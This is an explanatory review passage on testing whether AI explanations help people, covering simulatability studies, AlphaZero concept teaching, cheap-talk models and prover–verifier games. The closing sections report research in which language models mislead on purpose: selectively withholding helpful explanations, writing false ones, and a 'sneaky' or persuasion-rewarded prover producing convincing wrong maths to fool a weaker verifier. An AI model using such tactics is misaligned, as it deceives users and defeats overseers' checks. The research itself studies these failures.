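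This kind of help can backfire when the model makes a mistake. In one case, the second question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. According to the reasoning, El Temür had supposedly poisoned someone else, Kusala. Without the reasoning, the judge correctly predicted that the model would answer "El Temür". With it, the judge predicted the model would decline to answer, which seems to be the right response but isn't the one the model gave. The participants in Yang and colleagues' image study made a similar mistake when they expected the AI to recognise whatever they could.

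### Building the stand-in around a task

In all these tests, the student predicts a model's outputs or activations, but people use explanations for other purposes too. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) build a new student, or "agent", for each purpose. The researcher first decides what question participants would answer in a human study and what information they would see. The researcher then trains the agent on many examples of that information with the correct answers, and the agent's score is its accuracy on new examples.

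In one of their tasks, participants see the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture and have to say whether the price would rise if the item were longer. In another, they see how a model predicts people's incomes and have to say whether its training data contained an error in which the average age, 38, replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners. Twenty people did each version of each task, with 15 practice questions and 15 test questions. The agents in the table had far more practice.

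| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a longer item cost more? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Does the training data contain the error? | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was clearly better for the first task and SHAP for the second, for agents and people alike. No single score could have shown this, which is a strong argument for testing explanations on the explainee's actual task. A bank that wanted to help both applicants and auditors would need at least two agents.

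However, the agents were far more accurate than people. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's accuracy doesn't predict a person's, and that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, because complicated explanations overload people, screen layout affects them, and an agent can do well with an explanation that misrepresents the model. Instructions also affect how people use an explanation. In a pilot of the furniture task, the researchers told participants that a positive score for length meant that the item's length contributed to a high price. Many concluded that a longer item would cost more, which doesn't follow, and used this rule instead of learning from the practice questions.

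The agreement in the table is also partly due to the study's design. Participants in the pilots had struggled with three or more measurements, so the researchers used only two in the final version. With the eight or ten measurements that a bank might use, the agent could still do well while people might do no better with LIME than without it.

Chen and colleagues compared how accurately their agents and the people in Hase and Bansal's study predicted a model's outputs. An agent trained on 16 examples was about 12 points more accurate than people, both with LIME explanations and without explanations. LIME therefore raised accuracy by almost the same amount, 11.9 points for the agent and 11.2 for people. The human averages had margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so the close match could be due to chance. In the furniture task, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 39 points and people's by 21.

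### From a student's score to a person

Pruthi and colleagues tried their own protocol on 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and had to predict the classifier's output on 20 more. The workers scored 69% after attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and most of the student models' gains had been a few points. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ranking obtained with student models.

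A high student score shows that the explanations contain information about the model that some learner can extract and use. An explanation without such information can't improve a person's predictions either, except by chance or by making them concentrate harder, as the random heatmaps in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis may have done. But a high score doesn't show that a person can extract the information. For natural language autoencoders and jointly trained explainers, it also doesn't show that anyone but the explainer's training partner can read the message.

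A low score is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the student model rather than the explanation. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent in the furniture task with a different type of model, the new model did no better than chance after 16 examples with LIME but got 99.6% right after 64. A researcher who had stopped at 16 would have rejected the explanation that helped people most. People also know things that a small student model doesn't, so a reference to card debt might help them but not the model.

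Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. The bank could drop an explanation if several different students, with plenty of practice, learned nothing from it. It would still have to test the remaining ones on applicants, who each get one letter and no practice.

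## Do explanations aimed at an audience help the people in it?

A bank can find out whether its letters work only by watching what applicants do after reading them. Such studies are hard to run at scale, so researchers have recently replaced people with language models, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Directions to a hidden treasure helped the people who followed them, but GPT-4's explanations of its own answers hardly helped people predict its next answers.

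### Directions to a hidden treasure

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, asked 50 people to write directions to the treasure on each of 24 maps. The writers could see the whole map, but their readers would see only the area around their current position. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words.

The writers wrote more when a map had many corridors and dead ends (correlation 0.73) and less when it had many open junctions. They didn't write more when the treasure was further away. They seem to have written more where mistakes would be harder to correct, since a wrong turn wastes many steps among corridors and dead ends but is easy to fix at an open junction.

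To score the messages, Zhou and colleagues simulated an explainee. A language model translates the message into a policy, which suggests a move for each position, and a value map, which rates how promising each location is. "Go up twice" mostly affects the policy, and "top-left corner" the value map. A planning program then looks for the treasure with this guidance, seeing only its surroundings. If the guidance is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the program asks for a new translation. After several attempts, the message gets the score

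U = −α × Replan − β × Len + γ × Succ

Replan is the average number of translations the program requests per attempt, Len is the number of steps in its shortest successful attempt, and Succ is the share of attempts that reach the treasure. If every attempt fails, Len is the maximum number of steps allowed. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part matters. The following example compares two messages, using invented results and weights of 1, 0.1 and 10.

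| Message | Translations per attempt | Shortest successful path | Successful attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhere near the middle" | 4 | 30 steps | 20% | −4 − 3 + 2 = −5 |
| "Up twice, then left along the corridor" | 1 | 20 steps | 90% | −1 − 2 + 9 = 6 |

Like Harding and colleagues' goodness measure, the score builds on the rational speech act model, but it doesn't subtract what the explainee would have achieved without a message. On an easy map, a message could therefore score well even if nobody needed it. This doesn't affect comparisons between messages for the same map, which is how Zhou and colleagues used the score. They chose a good, a medium and a bad message for each map and tested them on new participants. Fifty people who could see the maps rated how helpful the messages were. Another 50 looked for the treasure without any message, and 150 looked for it with one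 message per map, getting equal numbers of good, medium and bad ones.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating, for each step from bad to medium to good | 17.87 points higher | 17.02 to 18.74 |
| Path length with a message, compared with none | 7.73 steps shorter | 6.12 to 9.05 |
| Path length, for each step from bad to medium to good | 3.65 steps shorter | 3.00 to 4.25 |

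People took about seven fewer steps with a good message than with a bad one, although the difference varied between maps. This comparison is more reliable than the one with no message, because the same people used both good and bad messages. Those who had no message took part in a separate experiment, so they may have differed from the others in some other way.

The simulated explainee also predicted people's ratings much better than message length did, and better than a version in which the language model chose each move directly, without first working out a policy and a value map.

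People did better with messages that told them what to do (a policy), and rated them higher. Their paths averaged 25 steps when the message contained a policy and 34 when it didn't. Messages with only a policy were rated 62.5 on average, compared with 25.0 for those that only described where the treasure was. Messages that combined the two averaged 64.2, and their lead of under two points over policy alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.106), although Zhou and colleagues suggest that people's ratings depended on the combination. The combination had a larger advantage on harder maps.

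People gave high ratings to 15 messages that the simulated explainee often failed with, and lower ratings to 19 that it did well with. Those 15 messages were about twice as long as the 19 (35 words compared with 17) and more often gave step counts (60% compared with 16%). One miscounted step in a careful-looking message such as "Up 3, right 2, down 4" makes every later step wrong. The raters may have overlooked this problem, or people may be better than the simulation at recovering from a miscount. Deciding between these possibilities would require comparing how well real explainees did with the two groups of messages.

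Giving route directions is simpler than explaining an AI system. In the game, everyone wanted the treasure, the explainer could see the whole map, and the explainees knew when they had found the treasure. Nobody has a comparably complete view of a large neural network, different audiences want different things from the network, and an auditor who misunderstands a classifier may never find out.

Following directions also takes little understanding. "Up twice, then left" is more like telling Bob to replace his roof than telling him why the house burned down. The maps came in 12 pairs that differed only in small details, so researchers could test understanding by giving people directions for one map and then none for the other. People who had learned something about the layout should be able to find a way around a new obstacle.

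### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In that game, the explainers were people who knew the answer. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach people something that only a machine had learned. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess without any human knowledge of the game and plays better than any person. The researchers searched its neural network for concepts, which are units of knowledge that they represent as vectors.

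To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest vector v (the one whose entries have the smallest total size) such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step,

where z⁺ is the network's activation in the preferred line and z⁻ its activation in a worse one. The vector then represents something that is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

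Many of these vectors represent ideas that people already know or that apply to a single position. To find concepts worth teaching, Schut and colleagues first tested each concept on a student model, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its play much less. The student test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than one in fifty of the original concepts.

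The explainees were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They got no verbal explanation and no names for the concepts. Showing them the solutions still counts as explanation under Cope and McBurney's definition, which includes any sequence of observations that improves understanding.

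One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced.

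A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the score also measures how well they could predict AlphaZero.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but with so few puzzles, one or two lucky guesses can noticeably change a score. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these counts and add up to a gain of 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be hard to attribute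 to luck alone, but the result is less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. After studying a dozen strange solutions, they may just have started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it, and they call their results a proof of concept. They had ruled out a similar explanation for the student model by also training it on random positions. They could have tested for this in people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, but there are very few world champions to recruit.

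The study used a student model to select the explanations and then tested them with people, which is the order Chen and colleagues recommend. But the grandmasters never saw the rejected concepts, so we don't know whether the filter helped. It could have discarded concepts that a person would grasp easily but an early version of AlphaZero would not.

### Writing for a level of education

Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster different concepts in order to cover more of them, and did not try to match the concepts to the player. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models can fit an explanation to a kind of reader. They collected 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" and had GPT-4 answer each one for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education.

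For 400 of the questions, three people playing the part of an educator judged which level each answer suited, and the majority decided. The researchers compared the results with answers they had found on the web themselves for 40 questions. They looked in research papers for answers for graduates, for example, and in the online forum Explain Like I'm Five for answers for elementary readers.

| Source of the answers | Share judged to suit the intended level |
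|---|---|
| A random guess among three levels | 33% |
| GPT-4 | about 50% |
| Answers that the researchers found on the web | 79% |

Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to suit high-school readers, whichever level it was writing for. Its answers for graduates were nearly twice as long as those for elementary readers and had a higher proportion of uncommon words. But on a standard measure of readability, the answers for all three levels mostly fell between high school and college. Three smaller models had the same problem.

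The comparison with the web is a little unfair to GPT-4. The researchers searched sources that cater to each level and chose the pages they thought most suitable from many, while GPT-4 had one attempt at each answer. The result shows that people can find suitable explanations, but not that they write better ones on request.

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues recruited adults at each level of education as learners. Each learner first saw an answer written for a randomly chosen level and said whether it introduced a new concept and whether that concept connected to something they already knew. Answers that did both counted as informative. If an answer contained nothing new, the learner next saw one written for the level above, and if the new concept didn't connect to anything they knew, they saw one written for the level below. Answers from the web were informative about 20% more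 often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, who found its graduate-level answers informative for 19% of the questions.

These experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Participants judged whether answers were suitable or informative, but nobody tested what they had understood, and using a better model would not fix this. A model could write answers that every educator assigned to the right level without teaching anyone why leaves change colour. A false explanation could also introduce a new concept and connect it to something the reader knows.

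### Predicting what an AI will say

When an explanation is about an AI system, researchers can test people's understanding by asking them to predict what the system will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes such a test with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In one of the two phases, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

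People's predictions were 61.4% accurate without explanations and 63.4% accurate with them. Each phase had 700 follow-up questions, 100 of each of seven types, so the gain was about 14 correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The largest gain was 6 points, for questions with added background facts. Accuracy fell by 2 points for questions that the older model GPT-3.5 had written. A gain this small is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that self-explanations consistently improve people's predictions.

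The volunteers' comments suggest why the effect was so small. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that GPT-4 would also apply to the follow-up. Many follow-ups were so close to the original question that people could guess the answer without help. Sometimes a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly concluded that it would call police officers dangerous.

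Language models benefited far more than people did. Explanations from three models, including GPT-4, raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of this gain may have come from judges declining to guess when they had no explanation, since the weaker judge then got only 40.5% of one type of question right, when guessing would get about 50%. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Testing only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

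People can also predict an AI correctly because they know the subject. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which knowing the subject didn't help, so participants could not project their own beliefs onto the AI. The 200 participants saw a jagged line with one stretch highlighted and predicted whether an AI would put the line in Class A or Class B. The class depended on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other parts of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the right stretch was hard to find without the highlighting.

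There was no AI. The researchers had made up the rule, so they knew exactly which stretch mattered and could shift the highlighting away from it by a set amount. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's supposed answer after each, and then predicted 20 new ones without feedback. Baer and colleagues call this kind of test, where the explainee sees the explanation of the case they have to predict, forward simulation. Such tests are vulnerable to leakage, but here the highlighting showed only where to look and appeared in the same way for both classes, so participants still had to read the line.

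| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. People were clearly less accurate when 70% or 55% of the highlighting was in the right place than when all of it was. The experiment was inconclusive about whether 85% was worse than 100%, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. There was no group without highlighting, so it is unclear whether the misplaced highlighting was merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right stretch.

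Even perfect highlighting helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw it, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed close to chance, so the average of 69% describes few of them well. If the bank's letters had a similar effect, applicants could improve on average even though about half of them had learned nothing, and the bank would need to find out which ones.

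According to Baer and colleagues, an earlier study of highlighted images also found no clear link between how correct the highlighting was and how well people predicted the AI, and on some datasets the more correct methods did worse. The explanations differed in appearance and complexity too, which may have hidden an effect of correctness.

### Feeling that one understands

When the volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers had explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose by only 2 points. If the bank sent its applicants a letter with this effect and then asked how confident they felt, it would think the letter had worked very well.

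Baer and colleagues found a similar gap. When the highlighting was fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When only 70% or 55% of it was in the right place, participants did little better than guessing, yet 40% and 37% still said they understood. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy when the highlighting was fully correct (between 0.28 and 0.43), though mainly among people who predicted well. Otherwise, the correlations were mostly close to zero. So ratings seem to be least informative when an explanation has failed, which is when researchers most need them. Hase and Bansal's results on users' ratings suggest the same.

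In the treasure hunt, ratings and performance did agree. One likely reason is that the raters could see the map and check whether a message would lead to the treasure. They were also judging a message for someone else, whereas participants in the other two experiments reported their own confidence or understanding. People who have only an AI's explanation can't check it this way and may have to rely on how convincing it sounds.

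People can also predict well without knowing the rule. Of the 23 participants who got at least 80% right with perfect highlighting, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the highlighting. Some may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the shape of a jagged line is hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate how the highlighted stretch looked with a class, without realising that the AI was using the same feature. An auditor in that position could predict the bank's decisions but would explain them wrongly to the regulator.

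### What a sound test needs

Suppose the bank has written one letter for refused applicants and another for auditors, and wants to know whether it was worth writing two. It would need to give some applicants and auditors no letter, because some would work out the reason for the refusal anyway. Ideally, it would give others a letter of the same length that explains nothing, because any letter might make people think harder about the application, as the random heatmaps may have done for readers of hotel reviews.

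The test should also use new cases. An auditor who reads why the bank refused one woman should have to predict its decisions about other people without reading any more letters. The grandmasters faced new puzzles, whereas the treasure hunters used each message on the map it described.

The delay between the explanation and the test also matters. The applicant has to avoid opening new accounts for seven months. If the bank tests her a minute after she reads the letter, she can repeat what it said, but she may have forgotten it by the time a shop offers her a store card. Half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished the whole experiment, including practice and test, in little more than 12 minutes, which is long enough to show that an explanation can work but not that its effect lasts.

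To find out whether adapting the letters helped, the bank has to give some people the letter written for the other audience. Suppose it assigns the letters at random, then tests whether applicants take the right step and whether auditors predict new decisions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Share who pass the test | No letter | Letter for applicants | Letter for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
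| Applicants | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Auditors | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Each group does best with its own letter, so in this case it was worth writing two. If the bank had given each group only its own letter, it would have seen only that both letters helped more than no letter. It would have seen the same thing if the auditors' letter was better written and helped 75% of both groups, and then it should send that letter to everyone. Joshi and colleagues came closest to the bank's design, because their learners first saw an answer for a randomly chosen level. But they asked the learners for their opinion of the answer and didn't test them on it.

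Such an experiment would need many people because each applicant either takes the right step or doesn't, which gives only one result per person. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 70% and 60% at the usual level of significance, a study needs about 350 people per group, more than took part in Zhou and colleagues' four experiments combined. Studies of auditors can be smaller because each auditor can predict many decisions. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group, making 20 predictions each, would be enough to detect a difference of about 9 points.

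## What changes when the explainer gains by misleading the explainee?

Nearly all the definitions so far assume that the explainer wants the explainee to understand. Cope and McBurney briefly address motive, remarking that an agent counts as an explainer rather than a deceiver only if it expects explanatory effectiveness, the gain in the explainee's understanding, to be positive. Because this test depends on what the agent expects, someone who sincerely passes on a mistake still counts as an explainer, and a liar whose lie happens to teach something counts as a deceiver.

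But a self-serving explainer can easily pass this test. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the auditor that its classifier uses the age of people's accounts, but leaves out that it also uses their postcodes. The auditor's understanding improves, as the bank expected, even though the bank chose its words to protect itself. Cope and McBurney call for research on explanation games in which the participants have conflicting aims. They also acknowledge that they assume anyone who understands something can judge whether to trust it.

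### How much a biased explainer can convey

The standard economic model of the first problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which examines how much a well-informed sender can tell a receiver who wants something slightly different.

Suppose the bank refuses another applicant because of his card debt. He has to pay off a share θ of it, and he thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His broker knows θ, but she earns commission on repayment plans, so she wants him to pay off θ + b, where the extra share b is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If he pays off a share a, his loss is (a − θ)² and hers is (a − θ − b)².

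He can't rely on exact figures from the broker. If he believed them, a broker who knew that 40% was enough would say 45% to get exactly what she wants. If he subtracted 5 points to allow for this, she would say 50%. Vaguer messages can be credible, because exaggerating would then move him much further than she wants. Crawford and Sobel show that when neither party can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. In this example, she can use at most three messages.

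| Share he needs to pay off | Her message | Share he pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13% | "A little" | 7% |
| 13% to 47% | "Some" | 30% |
| 47% to 100% | "A lot" | 73% |

If he needs to pay off 20%, she wants him to pay 25%. "Some" gets her 30% and "a lot" would get her 73%, so she has no reason to exaggerate. At each cut point, the two neighbouring messages must suit her equally well. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives from this that

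next cut point = 2 × this cut point − previous cut point + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b (20 points here) wider than the one below it. These increases add up to 2N(N − 1)b for N intervals, and this total must be less than 1 for the intervals to fit. Three intervals use up 0.6, while four would need 1.2. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three intervals puts the cut points at about 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 1 point she could use seven messages, and with a bias of 25 points or more she couldn't tell him anything he would believe.

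The three messages still remove 81% of the loss he would expect without her help. Her expected loss is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if he could trust her to give exact figures, so a law that forced her to tell the truth would benefit them both.

People seem to be more honest than the model predicts. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less information when their interests diverged from the receiver's, as expected, but their messages were consistently more informative than the model allows.

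A biased explainer can also be credible about matters she has no stake in. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The buyer can believe her when she says which one is better, because she doesn't care which one he buys. Her advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

The model assumes that the broker can say "45%" without penalty, whatever the truth is. This assumption fails when claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the opposite extreme, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the broker has a bank letter stating the figure, which she can hide but not alter. If the applicant assumed 50% whenever she kept quiet, she would show the letter whenever the figure was higher. He could then infer from her silence that the figure was below 50% and assume something lower, so she would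 show the letter in more cases. Eventually, he would take silence to mean that he had to pay off almost nothing, so she might as well always show the letter. This works only if he knows that she has it.

### Misleading by choosing what to explain

The applicant knows about the broker's commission and allows for it, but an explainee who trusts the explainer is easier to harm. Saha and colleagues tested this in their experiment with yes-or-no questions by making the explainer, a language model, work against the explainee in two ways. In one version, it wrote its usual explanations but gave them for the questions where it predicted they would help least. In the other, it imitated false explanations, such as one in which strawberries grow high up on trees and so suit a picker with back pain. The table gives the explainee's accuracy.

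| Share of questions explained | Usual explanations, random questions | Usual explanations, least helpful questions | Usual explanations, most helpful questions | False explanations, most helpful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 50.8% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.7% |

Choosing which questions to explain reduced accuracy far more than imitating false explanations did. Accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing, even though the explainer wrote nothing intended to deceive. It gave the bad explanations it would normally have written and withheld the good ones. The harm disappeared when it had to explain every question.

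The false explanations lowered the explainee's score by at most about 3 points compared with the usual ones, and it still did better than it did alone. Saha and colleagues note that many of these explanations were still helpful. The explainer may just have been bad at lying, in which case a more capable model could do more harm. Saha and colleagues also didn't combine the two methods.

### Training a model to write what a weaker one can check

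In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a deceiver helps to train an honest explainer. A strong language model, the "prover", writes solutions to grade-school maths problems. A much weaker one, the "verifier", scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The aim is for the verifier to accept the honest prover's correct solutions (completeness) and to reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write to fool it (soundness). Training alternates between two steps:

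1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It learns to get high scores from the verifier, with correct answers when it is helpful and with wrong answers when it is sneaky.

In the second step, V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is above zero, the prover's reward is V′ when the answer suits its role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

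The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's next round of training, so a trick that works in one round may fail in the next. Later tricks were subtler. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The wrong solution was clear and orderly but gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

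Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the right kind of answer over persuasiveness, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths. This resembles leakage, since the style reveals the verdict.

To test whether prover–verifier training benefits people, the study had 75 people judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Training the prover only to get answers right made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over successive rounds of prover–verifier training, people judged solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before any of this training,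 and the prover solved many more problems than that model. So the method mostly preserved the clarity that is lost when a prover is trained only to get answers right.

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. The evidence is weaker here because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the solutions from earlier rounds first. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

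In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that a model trained for clarity as well as correctness solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and try to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" finds the answer, and a "translator" rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it.

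| Kim and Lee's models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model with prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. But the single model did so badly that it may not be a fair comparison. Kim and Lee suggest it might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people.

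The translator has to support the solver's answer even when the answer is wrong. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version of the game, an honest translator must then make the wrong answer convincing, just as a sneaky one must. In the training they ran, however, they penalised the honest translator for doing this too well.

A solution that people can check also doesn't necessarily explain the model. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify an answer, from explainability, which shows how the model reached it. A clear solution explains why each flatmate owes $75, but it may be irrelevant to why the model answered $75. A translator's version probably is irrelevant to that, because a different model wrote it.

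### Misleading without meaning to

The broker and the sneaky prover both have a reason to mislead. An explainer with no such reason can do the same harm if its developers train it on a flawed score. Suppose everyone at the bank wants applicants to understand its letters, but the bank trains the program that writes them to get high ratings from applicants. People can feel that they understand when they don't, so the program may learn to write warm, confident letters that teach applicants nothing.

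Kirchner and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier, whether its answer was right or wrong. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The prover found wrong answers that scored well, though nobody had told it to give wrong answers. They then trained the verifier on these solutions and started again. The prover generally took longer to find weaknesses in later rounds, and some of the larger verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 training steps. In the same flawed pilot, however, people became no better at judging the solutions, so a score can become harder to cheat without the explanations becoming clearer to people.

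Cope and McBurney's test doesn't work well in this case. If the letter-writing program predicts only its rating, it has no expectation about the applicant's understanding, so it is neither an explainer nor a deceiver by their definition.

The remedies also differ. The bank can change its reward, for example by favoring letters that lead applicants to take the right step. Prover–verifier training similarly adds correctness to the reward, but this requires problems with known answers. The applicant with card debt can't change his broker's commission, so he needs some way to check what she tells him.

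### What protects the explainee

Checkable claims make lying harder, but only about things the explainee can check. The woman whose accounts were too young can confirm from her own records that they are 73 months old. She can't confirm that the bank requires 80 months, so a bank that wanted to mislead her could give her a true age and a false requirement. Checking each claim also does little to stop an explainer from misleading by choosing which true things to say. Everything the bank told the auditor about account age was true, so he would have found nothing wrong by checking it.

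Selection is harder when the explainee can ask questions. If the auditor asks whether the classifier uses postcodes, the bank has to admit it, refuse to answer, or lie. Refusing would make the auditor suspicious, because he knows the bank has the answer. But he has to think to ask about postcodes, and an answer he can't check is no more credible than an unprompted statement. For example, asking the broker three times whether she means 45% would not make the figure more credible. Kirchner and colleagues expect that several rounds of questions would help a verifier, but haven't tested this.

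A second explainer with different interests could raise points that the explainee would miss. Wolitzky shows that two biased senders can have reason to tell the whole truth if the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action both senders dislike. Kirchner and colleagues cite mixed evidence from people. In one study, debates between people did not help judges who were short of time, but in another, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was honest only half the time.

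Tests that the explainer doesn't control seem to be the strongest safeguard, because they work whatever the explainer's motive is. After the bank's explanation, the auditor can choose his own applications, predict the classifier's decisions and then run the applications through it. If he includes pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, some of his predictions will be wrong whether the bank lied, left something out or used a badly trained program, and he will know that something is missing.

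Such a test can still fail if the bank knows which applications are his, because it could process them by a different rule. It can also fail if the bank trains its explainer on his results, because the explainer could learn to exploit the test. Kirchner and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested their verifiers against new provers, some of them trained on different rewards.

An applicant can't run a test like this, because she has one application and may have to wait seven months for the result. A regulator could run the test for her by checking how many earlier applicants followed the advice in their letters and then got a loan.
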